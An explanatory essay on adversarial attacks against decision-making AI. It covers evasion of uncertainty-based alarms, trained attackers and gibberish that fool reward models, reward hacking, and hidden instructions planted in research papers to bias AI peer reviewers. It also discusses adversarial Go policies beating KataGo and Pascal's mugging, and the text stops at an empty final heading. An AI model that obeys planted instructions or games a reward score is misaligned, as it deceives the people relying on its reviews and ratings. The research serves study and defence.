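Uncertainty can even help the winery. A wine that is certain to have a quality of 6 is worth about 1.43 before costs. A wine with equal chances of 4 and 8 has the same average quality but is worth about 1.54, because in the formula each extra point of quality adds more value than the last. In another experiment, the winery raised both the predicted quality and its spread, and the model's probability that the quality exceeded 7.5 rose from almost zero to over 90%. An agent that maximises expected utility does not, in general, value an option less because it is unsure about it.

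The same three authors have since begun work on defences. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) accepts that Bayesian models are not inherently robust and adds an explicit attacker to the model.

### Uncertainty as an alarm

An agent that can't prevent a wrong estimate might still notice when an estimate is unreliable. It could compute its uncertainty for each input and refuse to act when that uncertainty exceeds a threshold. In an early study, *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) tested this with Gaussian processes, which are Bayesian models that place a distribution directly over functions. Simple uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial examples in many of their tests.

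A year later, the same group found a way around such thresholds. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) describes inputs that a Gaussian process misclassifies with high confidence and low uncertainty. Bayesian neural networks also misclassified these inputs, although the group had designed them to fool the Gaussian process. The uncertainty is also a function of the input, so an attacker can search for an input that produces both a wrong answer and low uncertainty.

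An attacker sometimes doesn't need to try to lower the uncertainty to avoid a warning. Suppose an attack on an average over many networks raises the average probability of a wrong digit to 99%. Networks that give this digit less than 50% can then make up at most 2% of the posterior, since otherwise the average would be lower. Nearly all the networks now favor the same wrong digit, and the closer the attack pushes the average to 100%, the less disagreement is left to give a warning.

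Feng and colleagues measured how this works out in practice. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and had each network discard the images it was most uncertain about. They then averaged its accuracy on the remaining images over every rejection rate from 0% to 99%. By their reckoning, a perfect alarm would score 87.5, discarding at random would score 50, and an alarm that always discarded the clean images first would score 12.5. Their strongest attack, PGD+, spends 40 steps on making the network wrong and 40 more on lowering its uncertainty, all within the same limit on the total shift. Under this attack the scores were:

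| How the network approximates the posterior | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 60.2 | 41.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.3 | 28.9 |
| Parameter-space variational inference | 20.3 | 24.9 |
| Function-space variational inference | 17.5 | 24.2 |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept some ability to detect the attack on MNIST, but not on FashionMNIST. The other three methods are approximations that need less computation, and all of them did worse than chance on both datasets. An agent relying on one of them would mostly discard honest inputs and keep attacked ones, so it would do better to ignore the warning. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's better result suggests that part of the failure comes from approximating the posterior poorly. But its score of 60 is still well below 87.5, and most practical systems are too large for the method.

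The strength of the attack made a large difference. Even ordinary PGD, which targets only accuracy, lowered the three approximations' scores to between 25 and 39 on MNIST. The same networks scored between 75 and 89 under the one-step FGSM, and discarding uncertain images helped. The uncertainty warning would therefore have looked quite good if it had been tested only against FGSM.

Coding errors had also made uncertainty seem better at detecting attacks than it was. In 2018 Smith and Gal reported that uncertainty could help detect attacks on a network that distinguishes cats from dogs. Feng and colleagues found that the code for the comparison images, which contained random noise, had clipped pixel values from a range of 0 to 255 to a range of 0 to 1. This removed most of the information from those images and made them nearly identical, so the network was very certain about them and the attacked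 images looked unusually uncertain by comparison. Once this and other errors were corrected, uncertainty detected the attacks no better than chance.

An attacker can also disguise inputs of a completely wrong kind. Feng and colleagues slightly altered pictures of clothing to lower the uncertainty of networks trained on digits. The networks then tended to reject real digits and keep the clothing, and even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored just below 50. Arce and colleagues did something similar with digits and letters, and found it easier to raise the uncertainty of genuine digits than to lower that of the letters. A rival could raise uncertainty to make an agent turn down good offers, or to set off so many false alarms that its operators relax the threshold.

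### Larger models

Exact Bayesian averages take too much computation for large models, so the evidence on those models comes from simpler measures of uncertainty. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, studied CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. They calculated its uncertainty from the size of its scores. Attacks frequently lowered both accuracy and uncertainty, so the uncertainty gave no warning. On one set of images, shifts of just 1/255 had this effect. The uncertainty became more reliable again after further training on attacked images, with an objective that covered uncertainty as well as accuracy.

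The more optimistic evidence mostly involves inputs that nobody has optimised against the model being tested. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares a standard image classifier with a version designed to represent uncertainty. On ImageNet-A, a fixed collection of difficult images, the second version is less confident in its mistakes. This helps when hard cases arise naturally, but an adversary with access to the model would keep searching until it found an image that produced a confident mistake.

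Results for language models are mixed. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) tested GPT-4o and several smaller models on factual questions after an attacker had tampered with the prompts. Accuracy fell, but one variant of the attack consistently raised the models' measured uncertainty above its normal level, which a monitor could have detected.

In other cases the uncertainty gives little warning even without an attacker. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when it is asked the same question several times. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, semantic entropy scored 0.58 at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was low because the model repeated common misconceptions consistently. An adversary who wants a confident wrong answer may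 therefore only need to ask about a popular misconception.

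## How are reward models led to score bad answers highly?

A reward model gives an answer to a prompt a single numerical score, and developers adjust a chatbot until its answers score well. Researchers have trained attackers that get leading reward models to rate bad answers above good ones. One of these attackers learned only from the reward model's scores, and its answers were gibberish.

### From comparisons to a score

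To collect training data, a developer shows people two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, links these choices to scores. If answers a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Training adjusts the network to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the choice people made. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the model gives that choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore adjusts the model most on pairs it ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 points to every answer to a prompt would not change it.

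The score is only loosely a posterior mean because training finds the one set of weights that best fits the comparisons, instead of averaging over all the sets that fit them well. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) treats the usual score as a maximum a-posteriori estimate, the most probable fit, and adds a normal distribution around it. Where comparisons are plentiful, the best fit and the average should be close. Far from them, very different scoring functions fit the data equally well, and the network returns the score from one of them. An ordinary reward model provides no measure of uncertainty, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, so its output doesn't show that such a score is a guess.

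The score also combines different people's preferences in a way that can depart from expected utility. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people disagree for reasons the model has no access to, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to the alternatives. In their example, a chatbot advises college applicants, most of whom are too well off to need information about a grant for poorer students. If the information is worth 10 to each of the 20% who need it and −1 to each of the others, whose time it wastes, its expected utility is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But people prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the fitted score is 1.4 points lower with the information than without.

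The Borda and expected-utility rankings agree when people disagree in the same way about every answer. In general, though, no amount of comparison data can recover the expected-utility ranking, because a comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the effect on the finished chatbot, which further training shifts towards answers with higher Borda scores. The people who supply the comparisons may also have a reason to misreport them. So the guarantee for correct posterior means does not cover a reward model, even when nobody is attacking it.

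### An attacker trained to find errors

In the experiments that follow, the attacker is a language model that researchers trained to attack reward models. It stands in for any outside party whose text a reward model scores. Such parties exist because developers use reward models to select training data and to moderate answers while a system is running, as well as to train chatbots (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*).

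An attacker that only maximises the target's score might write good answers. Bukharin and colleagues therefore rewarded their attacker for answers that a second reward model scored very low, provided the target still scored them above an ordinary chatbot's average for that prompt. If the second model is right about such an answer, the target has made a mistake. Removing the condition on the target's score reduced the success rate from 93% to zero. Giving the two models equal weight reduced it to 16%, so the second model's score needs more weight.

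The first test was synthetic and used a large reward model in place of human values, so that success could be measured exactly. The targets were smaller reward models trained on the large model's labels. An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacker's answer above another answer and the large model scored it below. The trained attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts, while the best alternative, a program that swaps words for synonyms, succeeded on 18.8%. Under a stricter standard, which required the large model to score the answer about two standard deviations below average, the attacker still succeeded every time, and no alternative succeeded more than 1.3% of the time.

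They then attacked three reward models that were among the best on a public benchmark, and four human annotators judged the results without knowing which method had produced which answer:

| Reward model under attack | Synonym swaps | Chatbot trained too long on the score | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% |
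| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% |

One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

The middle column shows results from an ordinary chatbot trained on the target's score for three times as long as was useful. Its answers were often still good, with quirks such as excessive formatting. This supports John_Maxwell's distinction between a system that optimizes for a high score and an attacker that searches for errors. Both used the same score, but the attacker did far more damage here.

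Human annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, but an AI judge, the large language model Llama 405B, confirmed only 24%. Part of the gap may come from a stricter rule for the AI judge, which had to give the same verdict with the answers in either order. But under the same rule it confirmed 82% of the attacks on Nemotron-4, so it may also have shared some of the 70-billion-parameter model's weaknesses.

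Bukharin and colleagues tested whether attacks transferred from one model to another, and found weak transfer for the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This method is therefore much harder to use for an outsider who can neither query the target model nor obtain a copy of it.

### What disagreement revealed, and the repair

Because the attack depends on disagreement between reward models, a developer might try to counter it by marking down answers on which the models disagree. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in their random seed and measured how the models' disagreement correlated with answer quality, again using the large model as the standard. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary answers, where disagreement accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in quality, and −0.70 on the attacker's answers, where it accounted for about half.

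A penalty on disagreement would mostly add noise to the scores of ordinary answers, but it could catch many of these attacks. The second figure needs some care, because the attacker was trained to produce large disagreements, which such a penalty is good at catching. An attacker that knew about the penalty could look for bad answers that both models score highly, much as the strongest attack on Bayesian image classifiers also lowered their uncertainty. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses errors shared by all the models.

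They used the attacks to repair the reward models. They paired each attack answer, labeled as rejected, with an ordinary answer that scored fairly high, labeled as preferred, so they needed no new human labels. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Chatbots trained with the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began, in which the score rises but real quality does not.

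The repair roughly tripled the computation needed and had little effect on how good the chatbot was at its best. It raised the reward model's benchmark score only from 83.3 to 84.0, so a developer who judged reward models by that benchmark would hardly have noticed the difference. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar. The repair also may not work against other types of attacker, since the reward model was trained against only one.

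### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Bukharin's attacker produced recognisable language. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) instead passed their attacker's output through a fixed scrambling step, so the reward model received meaningless text. The attacker learned by trial and error which outputs raised the score, using only the score itself and no second reward model.

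The main target, built on a Llama language model, had come first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-5 answer the same 100 prompts:

| Text | Mean score, Llama-based model | Share above GPT-5's answer | Mean score, Qwen-based model | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
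| Attack, first type of scrambling | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack, second type of scrambling | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Tokens are the word fragments from which language models build text. If the scores have their usual Bradley-Terry meaning, a lead of 16 points implies only about a one in ten million chance that a person would prefer the GPT-5 answer to the gibberish, though any reader could see at a glance that the gibberish is worse.

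The random tokens in the table were just as unfamiliar to the model but scored far below GPT-5's answers, which suggests that the high scores weren't just arbitrary numbers returned for unfamiliar text. Before the attacker had learned anything, text put through the second type of scrambling averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, and about 1% of it outscored GPT-5's answers. The scrambling stayed the same throughout training, so the whole rise of about 62 points came from the attacker's search, not the scrambling.

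The attacker could not have found these texts by chance. In groups of eight random texts for the same prompt, the highest score exceeded the lowest by less than 2 points on average. If random texts' scores followed a normal distribution with that spread, GPT-5's average score would lie about 30 standard deviations above their mean. Unfamiliar text gave the attacker a large region where no human comparison had constrained the scores, but the attacker still needed feedback to find the rare high-scoring texts. The high scores also depended on the text as a whole. With the first type of scrambling, attack texts cut to seven-eighths of their maximum length scored only about 7, while the full texts scored above 30.

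The target had not gone through Bukharin's repair, so the experiment does not show that the repair fails. But the repair used readable answers, so there is little reason to expect it to help against gibberish. Zhang and colleagues leave training on gibberish to future work. A developer could also add a filter that rejects text that isn't language. That would stop these answers, but an attacker could then search only readable ones, where Bukharin and colleagues had already found plenty of scoring errors.

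### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Since different reward models had different weaknesses, combining several is an obvious defence. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine their scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and taking the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

The rules can lead to different choices. Imagine that eight out of ten reward models give a suspicious answer 8 points and the other two give it 0, while all ten give an honest answer 6. The suspicious answer has the higher mean, 6.4 to 6, but the honest answer has the higher minimum, 6 to 0. Subtracting a tenth of the variance from the mean lowers the suspicious answer's score to about 5.4 and leaves the honest answer's at 6, so that rule also selects the honest answer.

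In the experiments, a chatbot either generated many answers and kept the one with the best score, or was trained on the score directly. In the first case, ranking answers by their lowest score or with the variance penalty prevented over-optimisation, but ranking them by the plain mean did not when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. In the second case, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot.

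Hahami and colleagues showed in 2026 that one formula connects the three rules. Imagine an adversary that can shift probability towards the lower scores in the ensemble, at a price β for each unit of shift, where the shift is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The value left after the adversary's best move is

−β ln E[e^(−r/β)],

where E averages over the ensemble's members. When shifting is very expensive, this equals the mean. When it costs almost nothing, it equals the lowest score. For the suspicious answer above, the formula gives 5.1 at β = 5 and 1.6 at β = 1. The variance penalty is the exact result when the scores follow a normal distribution, with 1/(2β) as the multiple of the variance. In other cases it can overshoot. At β = 0.5 it would put the suspicious answer at −3.8, although no member scored it below 0.

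A developer who uses the plain mean is therefore assuming that nobody will exploit the uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues also derive a counterpart from Bayesian inference, which adds a bonus for uncertainty instead of a penalty, much as uncertainty about a wine's quality could raise its expected value in the winery example. Averaging doesn't produce caution, so caution has to come from an assumption about an adversary. The estimates behind that caution are also rough, because with five reward models the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

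The imagined adversary can only shift weight between scores that some member of the ensemble has given. If all ten models score a bad answer 8, all of these rules return 8. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports several such cases. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and they did best when their members had differed since the start of pretraining, the first phase of training, on general text. Even so, some forms of reward hacking survived because every member made similar errors.

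Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much shared errors matter. Split each model's error into a part c that all J models share and a part u of its own, independent of the others. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Adding models to an ensemble shrinks only the part of the error that differs between models, and disagreement measures only that part. If each model's errors have a variance of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models reduces the variance to 0.625. Averaging infinitely many reduces it only to 0.5, the same as averaging two independent models. In one test with real reward models, an ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models.

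When a chatbot picks the best-scoring of K answers, they show that the average overstatement is at most √(2v ln K), plus any constant error for that prompt, where v bounds the variability of the average error. This bound grows with K in the same way as in the example with the worst of a hundred offers. With the numbers above, even an infinite ensemble would lower the bound by only 29%.

A developer cannot tell from the scores alone how much error the reward models share. If every model overrates an answer by 3 points, the scores look exactly as they would if the answer were 3 points better. The developer needs outside evidence of quality, such as the known solution to a mathematics problem. If that evidence is noisy, the developer cannot distinguish its noise from an error common to all the models.

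Afrin and Shihab also tested every combination of five reward models on school mathematics problems, with up to 32 answers to choose from. On the 120 test problems, a perfect selector could have found a correct answer about 37% of the time. The average of all five models found one 10% of the time, compared with about 7% for single models. Averaging reduced the overstatement more clearly than it improved the choice of answers, and no more complex rule for combining scores reliably chose better answers than the mean. The small chatbot that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the test is weak evidence about stronger systems. It also didn't include an attacker.

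Uncertainty penalties have worked better against some attacks that exploit a known conflict in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful answers from a chatbot. A standard reward model trained on ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the jailbreaks. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, reflecting the conflict between the two kinds of rating, and used the low end of that range. This reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy on harmless requests fell by only 2 percentage points. However, the jailbreaks were written to fool chatbots, and nobody had optimised them against this new score. Zhang's attack requires only a score to raise, so in principle an attacker could use it against the cautious score of an ensemble.

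### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly ask a general language model to grade answers in place of a trained reward model. A language model may follow instructions in the text it is grading, so an attacker can also try to raise a score by putting instructions in the answer. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it doesn't require a long search for text the judge scores highly. Zhang and colleagues list earlier findings that very short additions with no real content raised AI judges' scores, and that a program replying with structured nonsense could do well on automatic benchmarks.

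Outsiders began using the technique soon after chatbots could read web pages. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) describes how computer scientist Arvind Narayanan got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to produce false information in March 2023 by hiding text on a personal web page. Job applicants then hid instructions for screening software in their résumés.

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported the same trick in 17 research papers on the preprint site arXiv, with lead authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. The papers contained instructions to AI reviewers, hidden in white or tiny text. Lin found 18 such papers. Ten asked only for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept, and two for both. The other three gave a full outline of a flattering review, including which minor weaknesses to mention. The true number was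 probably higher, since authors could insert the text for a conference's private review and remove it before publication.

Lin cites an experiment in which injected instructions raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own trial, they had no effect when the user explicitly asked the AI for criticism. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) found that instructions an attacker had improved through repeated trials on a substitute AI reviewer raised scores more reliably than fixed ones.

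Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. One, whose paper a conference had rejected for it, told the Blog of the APA, in *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), that it was like putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals food. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected this defence in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The organisers argued that an author who offers a bribe is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer is not allowed to accept it. Lin adds that a real trap would contain a neutral instruction, whereas these instructions all favoured the author. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* for 2026 forbids such text and allows the organisers to reject every submission by an author whose paper contains it, whether or not all the co-authors knew.

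*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ICML organisers also hid an instruction of their own in every submitted paper, telling any AI system to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer who did not use AI had almost no chance of including both. The check flagged 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI and who had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. ICML rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers. The organisers estimated a probability of 0.0001 that at least one of the flagged reviews was a false alarm.

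These figures also show how vulnerable AI-assisted reviewing is to manipulation. In tests before the deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Reviewers then submitted the results without noticing, although the method was public for almost the whole review period. An instruction to praise the paper could have worked the same way. Another conference, AAAI, has made AI reviews an official part of its process, but it limits what authors could gain by manipulating them, because the AI reviews contain no scores and accompany human reviews instead of replacing them. Lin also recommends that journals compare the text stored in a file with the text visible on the page, which would reveal white lettering.

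NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, copied ICML's trap in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the reviewer Sören Auer found a hidden instruction, assumed that the authors had planted it, and at first rejected the paper. Treating attempted manipulation as evidence against a submission is usually sensible, just as a buyer should be wary of an offer from a saboteur. But the conference had planted this one, and Auer withdrew the objection only after finding the same kind of instruction in a second paper.

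## Can other agents offer moves, bargains or promises that an agent overvalues?

An adversary can lead an agent through a long series of moves, each of which looks harmless. Researchers have trained opponents that beat a superhuman Go program this way. An adversary can also propose a deal whose value depends on what the adversary does afterwards. Pascal's mugging is a puzzle about how much someone can extract from an expected-utility maximiser with only a promise of this kind. Such deals are also becoming a practical problem, because sellers can now write their claims for AI agents that shop for people.

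### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, has a neural network that takes any position and estimates KataGo's chance of winning and a probability for each possible next move. Before it moves, KataGo runs a tree search. It follows promising lines of play, applies the network to each new position, and uses the results to decide which lines to explore further and which move to make. The amount of search is measured in visits per move. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the chance of winning is an expected utility, which the search refines.

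KataGo learned by playing against itself, and its network learned to predict who won those games. The estimate should therefore be good in positions that KataGo tends to reach against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to lead it into other positions:

1. The opponent starts with a random network and plays against a fixed copy of KataGo.
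2. It learns only from its own turns, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
3. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Once it wins often enough, it faces a stronger version of KataGo, and later one that searches more.

The attackers had grey-box access. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal weights.

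The first opponent exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and this opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

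They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack. The new opponent coaxes KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99%. It often sees the danger only one move before the capture. The attack also worked without the patch:

| KataGo's search per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
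|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. It still lost most of its games with ten million visits, about 2,400 times as many, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Search relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches, so it corrects the mistake only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

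The opponent plays badly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by exploiting one specific misjudgement, which people can exploit too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the opponent's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The attack can sometimes work without access to the target. The opponent had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

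### Defending the Go program

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original opponent then won almost no games. Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new KataGo, using about half as much computation again as the first time, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

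Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence after more than a year of additional training, along with two others. In the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent and retraining KataGo against it. In the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the convolutional network that KataGo uses. They then trained new opponents against each defended program:

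| Defence | New opponent's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, KataGo version of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three of these opponents used some form of ring. In the nine-round experiment, each retrained KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the opponent it had just trained against, but the next opponent found a variant with, for example, a differently shaped group of stones inside the ring. To a human player, these variants look much alike and are about equally easy to counter. KataGo seems to have learned to counter each variant without learning how to counter rings in general.

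The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained another opponent against the version of KataGo from the last of the nine rounds, without letting the opponent see the earlier versions. Its training used less than 5% as much computation as KataGo's. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Another attack, which used no ring, won 91% of games against the first defence at 512 visits by inducing KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then stopped it from recapturing. This attack fared worse than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more.

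The transformer result suggests that the convolutional network did not cause the weakness. The original ring opponent won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program without having trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because training rarely leads a program to explore its weaknesses when its only opponent shares them.

In their experiments, KataGo could learn to resist a known attack with fairly little computation, but finding the attacks over the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as training against them. An attacker needs only one variant that the defender hasn't found, so the defender has to search far more than the attacker does. The reward models that Bukharin and colleagues repaired held up better, though against only one type of attacker. Tseng and colleagues propose faster ways of generating varied attacks, training methods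 that use a population of different strategies, and programs that keep learning while an adversary is probing them.

### Pascal's mugging

The rules of Go limit an opponent's moves, and the most KataGo can lose is the game. But someone making a promise can name any reward, however large, and the agent has to decide how much of the promise to believe.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) tells the story as a dialogue and credits the name to a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. An unarmed stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The stranger claims to have magical powers and offers to reward him the next day. Pascal maximises expected utility, which he measures in happy days of life. His utility has no upper limit, and he regards 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him.

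The mugger first asks how likely Pascal thinks it is that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise made that night, however generous. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10¹⁸. The expected gain is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days,

so Pascal hands over the wallet.

The mugger asks for Pascal's credence before naming a reward, so he can choose a promise large enough to persuade Pascal. If Pascal's credence is p and the wallet is worth one day, any promise of more than 1/p days will persuade him. Had Pascal answered one in 10³⁰, the mugger could just as easily have promised 10³² days. A very sceptical answer therefore doesn't protect Pascal as long as he applies the same probability to every promise.

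### Bounded utility

One reply is to cap Pascal's utility, say at the value he now places on a million happy days. With a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the mugger delivers, the offer's expected value is then at most 10⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶, or one ten-billionth of a happy day, so Pascal keeps his wallet whatever the mugger promises.

Bounding utility works without any view about who is making the promise, but it stops only promises that the agent finds almost incredible. If Pascal thought a plausible swindler had a one in 1,000 chance of keeping his word, Pascal would still hand over his wallet for a promise worth 1,000 days or more, even though his utility is bounded. The bound limits how much disbelief a large promise can outweigh, and ordinary fraud has less disbelief to overcome.

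It also changes what the agent wants. With a smooth bound such as

U(N) = 10⁶ × (1 − e^(−N/10⁶)),

the first few happy days count almost fully. But going from 10 million happy days to 20 million adds only about 45 units of utility, roughly as much as the first 45 days. Someone who thinks that twice as many happy days really are twice as good, as Bostrom's Pascal does, would have to accept this as a distortion for the sake of resisting muggers.

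### Credence that falls as the promise grows

Pascal has a better answer early in the dialogue, before the talk of magic. The mugger offers to bring back 100 livres in exchange for the 10 in Pascal's wallet, and Pascal puts the chance that he will pay at perhaps one in 1,000. The mugger then offers 20,000 livres. At one in 1,000, that offer would be worth 20 livres, twice what the wallet contains. But Pascal thinks the larger payment is much less likely, partly because he doubts that the mugger has so much money. To refuse, he only has to put the chance below one in 2,000.

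This reply amounts to modelling the speaker. A liar can name a large sum as easily as a small one, while an honest person can promise only what he can pay. Suppose liars name every sum equally often, and each tenfold increase in the sum makes people who would pay it a hundred times rarer. If a promise of 100 livres has an expected value of 0.1 livres, a promise of 1,000 has an expected value of 0.01, and larger promises are worth even less. If honest payers become only ten times rarer at each step, the expected value stays at 0.1 livres however much the mugger promises. If they become three times rarer, the expected value rises at each step, and a large enough promise justifies handing over the wallet. The reply works against every promise only if credence falls at least in proportion to the increase in the sum.

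The calculation follows the same rule as for the worst of a hundred offers, since Pascal conditions on somebody having made this particular promise. The mugger tells a story about magic to defeat this calculation. A person with 100 livres may not have 20,000, but somebody who can create any finite amount of happiness could deliver a vast amount as easily as a small one. If Pascal gives that hypothesis a fixed positive probability, his credence in the promise never falls below that level, and the mugger can promise more than enough to make up for the low probability. Bostrom's Pascal makes this mistake when he states one probability for all possible promises.

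He could avoid it by making his credence in the powers themselves fall as their extent grows, so that he considers the power to grant 10¹⁸ days far less likely than the power to grant 10⁶. It's harder to justify a decline that steep. Experience with liars gives him good reason to distrust large promises of money, but nobody has a record of magicians from which to estimate how their powers are distributed. If he chooses the rate of decline just to keep his wallet, he is adjusting his beliefs to suit his decision.

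The post *Loss aversion?* argues that the mugger's claim should also make Pascal take other hypotheses more seriously, for instance that the mugger is an evil tempter who will punish him for accepting. Such possibilities could cancel the promised reward, but only if they are almost exactly as likely. If 10¹⁸ days are at stake on each side and Pascal's credence in the reward is 10⁻¹⁶, he should refuse only if the probability of the punishment is at least 99% as large. If the mugger multiplies the promise by 1,000, and the imagined punishment grows equally, that threshold rises to 99.999%. Few people could defend such a precise comparison between these hypotheses.

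The same post argues that an agent open to this mugging has a problem even before it meets a mugger, because tiny chances of vast rewards already dominate its decisions. This is true of an agent with Pascal's utility function and a fixed minimum credence. The mugger still matters because he can choose which of these tiny chances the agent attends to and collect the payment.

Russell (2022) continues the dialogue in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, where a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected utilities. Russell examines how far this would help Pascal plan against future muggings. The friend's advice is close to the correction for the optimizer's curse, since a calculated gain of 99 days is more suspect when it comes from multiplying two numbers that Pascal can hardly judge.

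In another version, the mugger threatens to simulate and torture people unless the victim pays. For this case, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* separately proposes that the agent commit in advance to ignoring blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. A blackmailer who knows about this commitment has no reason to make threats. The commitment doesn't protect the agent from Bostrom's mugger, who appears to offer a trade that benefits both sides.

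### What a sentence is worth to an AI shopper

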